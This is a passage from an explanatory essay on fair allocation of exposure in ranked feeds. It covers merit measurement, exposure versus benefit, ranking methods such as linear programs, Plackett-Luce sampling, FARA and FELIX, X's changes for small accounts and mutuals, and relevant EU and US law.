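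The second objection is that users have a right to choose what they pay attention to. Brown replies that users could still follow, block and scroll past, and that the current ranking is also based on guesses about what they want. The third objection is that floors would cost platforms and influencers money. Brown compares floors with cigarette health labels, which also hurt an industry.

A harder problem is how much attention floors would use. If 1% of accounts used the full allowance of 5,000 impressions, the average user would have to see 50 guaranteed posts a week. If 10% did, it would be 500, or about 70 a day. Brown says the right numbers would vary by platform and calls for simulations to set them, so his proposal doesn't depend on any particular figure. But the floor has to be lower if more people use it.

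A floor on impressions is also a weak guarantee of being heard, because a platform could meet it by placing political posts where people flick past them. A floor on estimated examinations would be closer to Brown's aim, though harder to check.

### Merit comes from past engagement

Standards based on merit need a measure of it, and platforms mostly infer merit from engagement, which past exposure has already shaped. In the extreme case, the standard approves whatever ranking it is supposed to judge. Suppose all six applicants are equally relevant, with a score of *ρ*, and the site treats raw click counts as merit. The applicant at rank *r* gets exposure *v(r)* and clicks *v(r)* × *ρ*, so exposure divided by merit is

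$$\frac{v(r)}{v(r)\,\rho} = \frac{1}{\rho}$$

This is the same at every rank, so the site passes the test of proportional exposure, even though the first applicant gets 2.8 times the exposure of the last and is no better.

Defenders have a good answer to this version of the problem, because dividing clicks by the chance that a viewer examined the item recovers its true relevance. But the correction doesn't help people whom nobody has seen, and it doesn't remove the prejudices of those who click. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (*Fair ranking*, 2022) add that platforms know more about people who have been there longer, so errors fall mostly on newcomers. Biega and colleagues treat the system's own predictions as the best evidence available, and suggest equal attention when a bias is likely and nobody can confidently correct it.

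Proportional exposure also limits the damage from wrong scores. If the 0.03 gap between the men and women is an error, sorting causes a 45% loss of exposure for the women, while the proportional rule causes a loss of about 4%. A flawed measure of merit is therefore a reason to move away from sorting, even if it doesn't determine the ideal distribution.

### Exposure is not the same as benefit

Equal exposure can bring unequal results if users treat people differently. Patro and colleagues imagine two employers who each see a ranked list of three workers, with attention of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three ranks. One employer sees a red worker first and two blue workers below. The other sees a blue worker first and two red workers below. Each group has a total exposure of 1. But if the second employer ignores blue workers and treats the two red ones as first and second, the red group's actual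 exposure is 1.5 and the blue group's is 0.4.

The timing of exposure matters too, especially in feeds. In another of their examples, two news agencies publish equally good stories about the same event, and a platform gives them turns at the top. The first agency gets 0.6 of readers' attention at first and 0.4 later, and the second gets the reverse. Each agency's total is 1, but if interest in the event halves before the second turn, the totals weighted by interest are 0.8 for the first agency and 0.7 for the second.

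A fairness rule can also reward manipulation. If a system divides exposure equally among posts and two creators have two posts each, each creator gets half the exposure. If one of them uploads an undetected copy of a post, that creator has three of the five posts and gets 60%. Dividing exposure equally among creators instead removes the incentive to copy posts but gives creators a reason to open more accounts.

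Exposure can even do harm. *Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents that contact people on a dating platform, some of whom don't want to hear from them. Based on a survey of 2,499 users, it calculates that if agents contacted a tenth of women and a tenth of men, women would get about 1.7 times as many unwanted contacts per person, because they were less receptive on average. Equalising the unwanted contacts would mean contacting fewer women. The paper is about people who receive contact, not creators, but a creator whose post reaches a hostile audience has a similar problem.

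Those who defend exposure as the measure of fairness can reply that platforms control it. Benefits also depend on users' prejudices, what creators want and events elsewhere, and a platform would need to know all of these to equalise benefits. Saito and Joachims offer a partial solution by counting only exposure to users who would find an item relevant. This accounts for the chess creator shown to football fans, but not for the biased employer, because the relevance scores include the bias.

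### What users want

Users also have a claim, because they open a feed to see posts they will like, and every standard that departs from sorting by relevance shows them some posts they will like less. Singh and Joachims treat fairness as a trade-off between users' interests and the rights of those being ranked. Users lose very little when relevance is nearly equal, as with the six applicants, but they can lose a lot when it isn't. The size of that loss is part of the case for or against a standard.

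Some users also gain. Diaz and colleagues point out that always favouring one group's preferred results serves everyone else worse. Brown makes a similar point about politics, where people can only choose among ideas they have come across.

Some creators may get most of the exposure because most people prefer them. If far more users want football than chess, football creators should get more exposure under any rule that respects users. Under merit-based standards, this is fair unless the gap in exposure is much larger than the gap in preference. Unequal demand is a stronger objection to equal exposure and to Brown's floor, which apply regardless of demand.

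Brown replies that low reach is poor evidence of low demand when few people have seen a post. This argument is strongest for a newcomer's first posts. An account whose posts have repeatedly failed with a suitable audience of 500 people has already had the hearing that the charity principle was meant to provide. Under Brown's proposal, it would still keep its guaranteed impressions, because he values the standing that comes with an equal opportunity to be heard, even for people who never use it.

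## Ranking methods that redistribute exposure and what they cost

When a platform shares out exposure in proportion to relevance, users sometimes see a less relevant post first. Suppose a feed holds two posts, A with a relevance of 0.6 and B with 0.5, and users always examine rank 1 but examine rank 2 only half the time. If A always comes first, it gets twice B's exposure although it is only 1.2 times as relevant. If B always comes first, it gets twice A's exposure despite being less relevant. Neither order gives A 1.2 times B's exposure, so the platform has to alternate between them.

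### The price of sharing the top rank

Let *q* be the share of sessions in which A comes first. The two exposures are

$$E_A = q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5 + 0.5q, \qquad E_B = 1 - 0.5q$$

Setting *E<sub>A</sub>* to 1.2 times *E<sub>B</sub>* gives *q* = 7/11, or about 64%. Expected engagement per session is 0.6*E<sub>A</sub>* + 0.5*E<sub>B</sub>*, which simplifies to 0.8 + 0.05*q*.

| Rule | A first | Exposure of A | Exposure of B | Expected engagement | Loss |
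|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.850 | none |
| Accept a 1% loss | 83% | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.842 | 1.0% |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 64% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.832 | 2.1% |
| Equal exposure | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 2.9% |

With these two ranks, proportional exposure never loses more than about 2.6% of engagement, even if B is much less relevant than A. As B's relevance falls, the rule puts A first more often, and once A is twice as relevant as B, sorting by relevance already gives the right ratio. Equal exposure can lose much more, and would lose 19% of engagement if B's relevance were 0.1.

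A platform can sometimes give groups equal exposure while hardly varying the ranking, by interleaving their members. Singh and Joachims tried this on 25 news articles, 15 from one source and 10 from another. The best ranking that gave the two sources equal average exposure varied only in the first few ranks.

### From probabilities to actual rankings

With more posts, the platform has to choose among many more orders. Ten posts have 3.6 million. Singh and Joachims avoid searching through them by working with the probability *P<sub>i,j</sub>* that post *i* appears at rank *j*, which takes only 100 numbers for ten posts. They look for the probabilities that give the most engagement:

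$$\max_P \sum_i \sum_j \rho_i \, P_{i,j} \, v(j)$$

Each post must appear somewhere, so its probabilities add up to 1, as do the probabilities at each rank. The fairness rule adds more equations. For proportional exposure, these are *E<sub>A</sub>ρ<sub>B</sub>* − *E<sub>B</sub>ρ<sub>A</sub>* = 0 for each pair of posts. The problem is linear in *P*, so standard linear programming software can solve it exactly.

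For example, posts A, B and C have relevance 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The table shows one solution under the 1/*r* curve, counted over 30 sessions.

| Post | Sessions at rank 1 | Sessions at rank 2 | Sessions at rank 3 | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0.73 |
| B | 9 | 14 | 7 | 0.61 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 23 | 0.49 |

The exposures are in the ratio 6 : 5 : 4, as the rule requires, and engagement is 4.3% lower than with sorting. But a platform can only show complete orders, so it has to turn the table into a list of them. The Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem guarantees that this is always possible. The platform picks an order whose cells in the table are all above zero, uses it as many times as the smallest of those cells allows, subtracts those uses from the table, and repeats.

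1. The order A, B, C uses the cells 14, 14 and 23, so the platform can show it 14 times. That leaves 16 sessions.
2. The order B, A, C now uses the cells 9, 16 and 9, so the platform can show it 9 times. That leaves 7 sessions.
3. The order C, A, B fills the remaining 7.

The platform then draws one of the three orders for each session, with probabilities of 47%, 30% and 23%. Singh and Joachims suggest making the draw depend on the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same order.

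Other sets of orders give the same exposures. Showing A, C, B in 16 sessions, B, C, A in 12 and A, B, C in 2 also gives the three posts 0.73, 0.61 and 0.49. Average engagement is identical, because it depends only on each post's total exposure, but C, the weakest post, never comes first in these orders.

Linear programs are harder to use in feeds than in search. A single session with 500 candidates has 250,000 unknown probabilities. Singh and Joachims solve the problem for one search at a time, with one set of relevance scores, but a creator's exposure on a feed adds up over users with different tastes, and a program that covered all of them would be far larger. Tu and colleagues note that the running time of such methods makes them difficult to apply to large datasets. When no ranking can meet the rule, the program has no solution, and the platform has to loosen the rule.

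### Drawing the order from scores

A cheaper approach is to give each post a positive weight *w* and draw the order one post at a time. The chance that a post comes next is its weight divided by the total weight of the posts still waiting. This is the Plackett-Luce model, and the probability of a complete order is

$$P(\text{order}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{w_{(k)}}{w_{(k)} + w_{(k+1)} + \dots + w_{(n)}}$$

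where *w*<sub>(k)</sub> is the weight of the post at rank *k*. A platform can get the same result by adding a particular kind of random noise (Gumbel noise) to the logarithm of each weight and sorting once, so the method fits easily into an existing feed.

Using relevance as the weight does not make exposure proportional to relevance. In the two-post example, A would come first in 0.6/1.1 = 55% of sessions and get only 1.06 times B's exposure. For A to come first in the 64% of sessions that proportional exposure requires, the weights must be in the ratio 7 to 4. Finding the right weights for longer lists takes training. Tu and colleagues list two methods, PG-Rank and PL-Rank, that train a scoring model with this kind of sampling to balance relevance and fairness.

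Sampling is also less flexible than a linear program. Every weight is positive, so every order has some chance of appearing, and no choice of weights could produce the table above, where C never appears at rank 2.

Chance also affects how much exposure a post gets. Over 10,000 sessions, the share with A first will almost certainly be within a percentage point or so of 64%. Over 11 sessions, the expected number is seven, but five or nine would not be unusual. A post with a small audience and a life of a day or two may therefore never get the exposure that the probabilities imply. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FARA*, call methods of this kind "open-loop" because their scores stay the same however much exposure each post has already had.

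### Keeping track of who is owed exposure

A controller corrects the scores as it goes. It keeps a running total of each post's exposure, compares it with the post's fair share, and adds part of the shortfall to the post's score:

$$s_i = \rho_i + \lambda\,(F_i - E_i)$$

Here *E<sub>i</sub>* is the exposure of post *i* so far, *F<sub>i</sub>* is the exposure it should have had by now, and *λ* sets how strongly the system reacts to the gap between them. Take the two posts from the first example, with *λ* = 0.5. In session 1, A comes first because it is more relevant. B has then had 0.5 of exposure and should have had 0.68, so its score rises to 0.59, while A's falls to 0.51. B therefore comes first in session 2. The method uses no randomness, and the posts that come first over 11 sessions are A, B, A, A, B, A, A, B, A, B, A. Post A comes first seven times, which gives A an exposure of 9 and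 B an exposure of 7.5, exactly the target ratio of 1.2.

The same approach works for creators if the totals cover all of their posts. But most controllers plan only the next session, which Yang and colleagues criticise. In an example like theirs, post C has had far too little exposure, so a controller may put it straight to the top, giving the order C, A, B, although C is the least relevant post. The alternative is to plan several sessions together and show A, C, B in each.

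With the relevance scores and 1/*r* curve used above, moving C from rank 3 to rank 1 for one session gives it an extra 0.67 of exposure and lowers expected engagement by 0.117. Planning over four sessions, each in the order A, C, B, gives C the same extra exposure and lowers expected engagement by 0.067 in total. The single move takes most of C's extra exposure from A, the best post, while the planned change takes all of it from B. Planning therefore preserves more engagement only if the exposure rule allows B to lose that much. If the rule fixes every post's total exposure exactly, planning can't reduce the average loss, only spread it more evenly over sessions.

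*FARA* plans in two stages. It measures unfairness by taking, for each pair of posts *x* and *y*, the squared gap

$$(E_x\,\rho_y - E_y\,\rho_x)^2$$

and averaging over all pairs. The first stage decides how much exposure each post should get over the coming sessions to make this average as small as possible. The amounts must add up to the exposure available, no post can get more than it would by always being first, and expected engagement can't fall by more than a chosen percentage. Because the formula has no terms beyond squares, the calculation of future unfairness is exact, however many sessions the plan covers. The second stage builds rankings that deliver the planned amounts.

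In tests on three partly synthetic datasets, Yang and colleagues found that *FARA* significantly outperformed existing fair ranking methods. But the method plans future sessions for the same search, while each session in a feed has a different user and different posts. To use it, a feed platform would have to forecast who will open the app and what they will like.

### When the exposure estimates are wrong

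Every method so far relies on the position curve, which platforms have to estimate. Suppose a platform wants post A to get 1.2 times as much exposure as post B and believes that users examine rank 2 half as often as rank 1. It puts A first in 64% of sessions. If users actually examine rank 2 only a quarter as often, the exposures are 0.73 and 0.52, so A gets 1.39 times B's exposure. To reach the target, the platform should have put A first in 58% of sessions. If instead both posts fit on the screen and users examine rank 2 80% as often as rank 1, the 64% share gives A only 1.06 times B's exposure.

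A controller doesn't correct this error, because it adds up exposure using the same wrong curve. It will settle at 64% and record no shortfall.

The error can also distort the relevance estimates. Suppose the platform collected its data while A was always first. Users liked B in 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5% of sessions. Dividing by the assumed examination rate of one half gives B an estimated relevance of 0.25, half its true value. A now seems 2.4 times as relevant as B, which is more than the factor of 2 in exposure that the platform thinks sorting produces. The platform therefore keeps A first in every session and concludes that B gets at least its fair share of exposure. In fact, A has four times B's exposure and is only 1.2 times as relevant. A platform could make this mistake by assuming the logarithmic curve in a feed where attention falls much faster.

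Exposure can't be estimated from rank alone when an item stands out and draws extra attention. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke, 2022) addresses this problem. In academic search, a paper with 500 citations stands out if the others in the list have about ten, but not if several others also have about 500. A platform that shows rankings like the first list doesn't know how much exposure each item gets, so it can't tell whether its policy is fair. It will also overestimate the relevance of items that got more attention than its model assumed.

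Their method, FELIX, relies on the fact that different sets of orders can give the same exposures. It first solves the linear program, then searches for a set of orders that avoids the problem rankings. In the three-post example, suppose B and C draw unusual attention whenever they share the top two ranks. The set with A, B, C in 14 sessions, B, A, C in 9 and C, A, B in 7 never puts B and C in the top two together. The set built mainly on A, C, B and B, C, A does so in 12 of the 30 sessions.

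Heuss and colleagues found that FELIX greatly reduced the number of rankings containing such outliers without lowering relevance or fairness. They also extended the linear program to cases where the user sees only the top few items, which is closer to how feeds work. The platform still has to know in advance which combinations distort attention. In a feed, a post could distort attention because of a huge like count, a face, a bright colour or breaking news.

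### Reserved places for small accounts

Platforms also redistribute exposure with simple rules, without a fairness formula. X, for example, reserves a place for posts by small accounts. In the code published in August 2026, a post was eligible if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and the post had fewer than 1,000 impressions. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system could lift one such post in each feed to about rank 15 or 16.

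The rule moves little exposure. In a feed of 35 posts, rank 16 receives about 1.5% of the exposure under the 1/*r* curve and about 2.3% under the slower-falling Yule-Simon curve (*ρ* = 0.5). If the reserved post has a relevance of 5% and the others have 10%, the user's expected number of likes falls by less than 1% under 1/*r*. Moving the reserved place to rank 1 would multiply both the benefit to small accounts and the loss to users by 16 under the same curve.

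By December, the rule had changed. Mick reports that it now covers new original posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers, for the first two hours or 200 views, and that X shows them only to people who read the post's language. Early likes help determine which post gets the place, so an account with 300 followers competes with accounts that have 40,000 and can collect early likes much more easily. The rule can therefore end up mainly benefiting the largest accounts below its threshold.

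### X's boost for mutual followers

In July 2026, X changed its algorithm to make posts more visible to the author's mutuals (followers whom the author follows back), which shifts exposure between accounts regardless of their size. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the announcement by Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, who called the change "a small tweak". X had noticed that its algorithm lacked information about whether accounts were mutuals, and that replies had come to feel like "a battleground" among strangers.

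In the published code, the boost raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts by mutuals. If the predicted chance of a reply is 1%, the post gains 0.15 points, the same as from a 30-percentage-point rise in the chance of a like at the August weights. The boost adds almost nothing to a mutual's post that the user is unlikely to answer.

In a comment added to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier later said X had given the reply prediction "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The code instead adds 15 to a weight of 5, which quadruples it. Bier may have been referring to the added 15, or to an earlier setting.

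The boost probably helps small accounts more than large ones. If someone has 200 followers and follows 150 of them back, it can apply to three quarters of their followers. If someone has a million followers and follows 500 accounts, it can apply to at most 0.05%. But a newcomer whom nobody follows gains nothing, and people who agree to follow each other could exploit the rule.

The only figures for the effect on the whole platform are second-hand. The news aggregator Digg reported that a July change at X favouring smaller accounts had raised original posts by 1.8% and lowered time spent by 0.13%. Bier's announcement contains neither number. The dates match, so Digg was probably describing the boost for mutuals, but this is not confirmed. If the figures are right, posting rose noticeably while time spent fell slightly. Even that fall is not trivial at this scale, since one of Instagram's viewing-time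 terms, used alone in its simplest form, raised time in the feed by only 0.20%.

Individual users noticed a difference. According to *Twitter Thoughts For You* (thezvi, 2026), one blogger who follows fewer than 300 accounts had an AI model count the first 300 posts in the feed. Of those posts, 37% came from followed accounts, up from 27% in April. The post also quotes users who were delighted to see their friends again, and others who complained that their feeds now contained almost nothing else. The count covers one person's feed, and X may have made other changes between April and July.

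### Live tests and simulations

Evidence from live platforms on giving creators more exposure is scarce. *Producer Engagement* reports an experiment on a social media platform in which users who received a boost as content producers spent significantly more time on the platform than a control group. Simulations of fair ranking leave out this effect. If exposure encourages creators to stay, their extra activity may offset some of the engagement lost by reordering posts.

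According to the paper, however, such comparisons have fundamental drawbacks in two-sided markets, where a platform serves both creators and their audience. One problem is that creators compete for the same attention. Suppose 100 creators get 100 views each and the platform boosts half of them. The boosted creators rise to 110 views and the others fall to 90, so a comparison of the two groups shows a 22% gain. But boosting all 100 would leave everyone with 100 views. For the same reason, such comparisons could overstate how much creators' activity would rise if the platform boosted everyone.

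Simulations such as those for *FARA* and the method of Tu and colleagues can measure exactly how exposure divides among providers, because the researchers know each item's relevance and set the position curve themselves. But they assume that whether a user looks at an item depends only on its rank, so they cannot show what happens when the curve is wrong. They also measure how much ranking quality falls, not whether people spend less time on the app or close it.

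The 2.1% in the two-post example and the 0.13% reported for X measure different losses. The first is likes lost when a rule controls the top rank in every session, and the second is time lost after a change to a single weight that leaves many posts where they were. A live test of a full fairness rule, with creators and users both divided into separate groups, would give a better estimate of how much engagement such a rule loses.

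### What the law requires

European law mostly requires platforms to explain their rankings and lets them decide how to allocate exposure. Regulation 2019/1150, which has applied since July 2020, covers platforms that connect businesses with consumers. These platforms must state in their terms the main parameters that determine ranking and why those parameters matter more than others. If a business can pay to rank higher, the terms must explain how. Platforms don't have to disclose the algorithm itself. The regulation can benefit creators who sell goods to consumers through a platform, but not people who post for fun. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing it because newer laws overlap with much of it.

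The Digital Services Act extends the duty to explain to online platforms in general, except small companies. Article 27 requires them to set out in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed. These rules protect users' ability to understand and choose, but don't entitle creators to a share of the exposure.

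If a platform demotes a post because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, Article 17 requires it to tell the author why. It doesn't have to explain a low rank that results from the system predicting few likes. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their recommender systems pose to freedom of expression and elections. This could lead them to change their ranking, but the Act sets no target for how to divide exposure.

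A few rules restrict how platforms allocate exposure, but only narrowly. The Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from other companies. Germany's Interstate Media Treaty bars large platforms from discriminating against journalistic content, for example by systematically departing from their published ranking criteria without good reason. A platform that ranked everyone's content strictly by predicted engagement would satisfy both, however unequal the resulting exposure.

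In the United States, a law that imposed a fair share of exposure would also have to survive a constitutional challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the curation of feeds such as Facebook's as expressive activity protected by the First Amendment. The majority left open whether that protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave.
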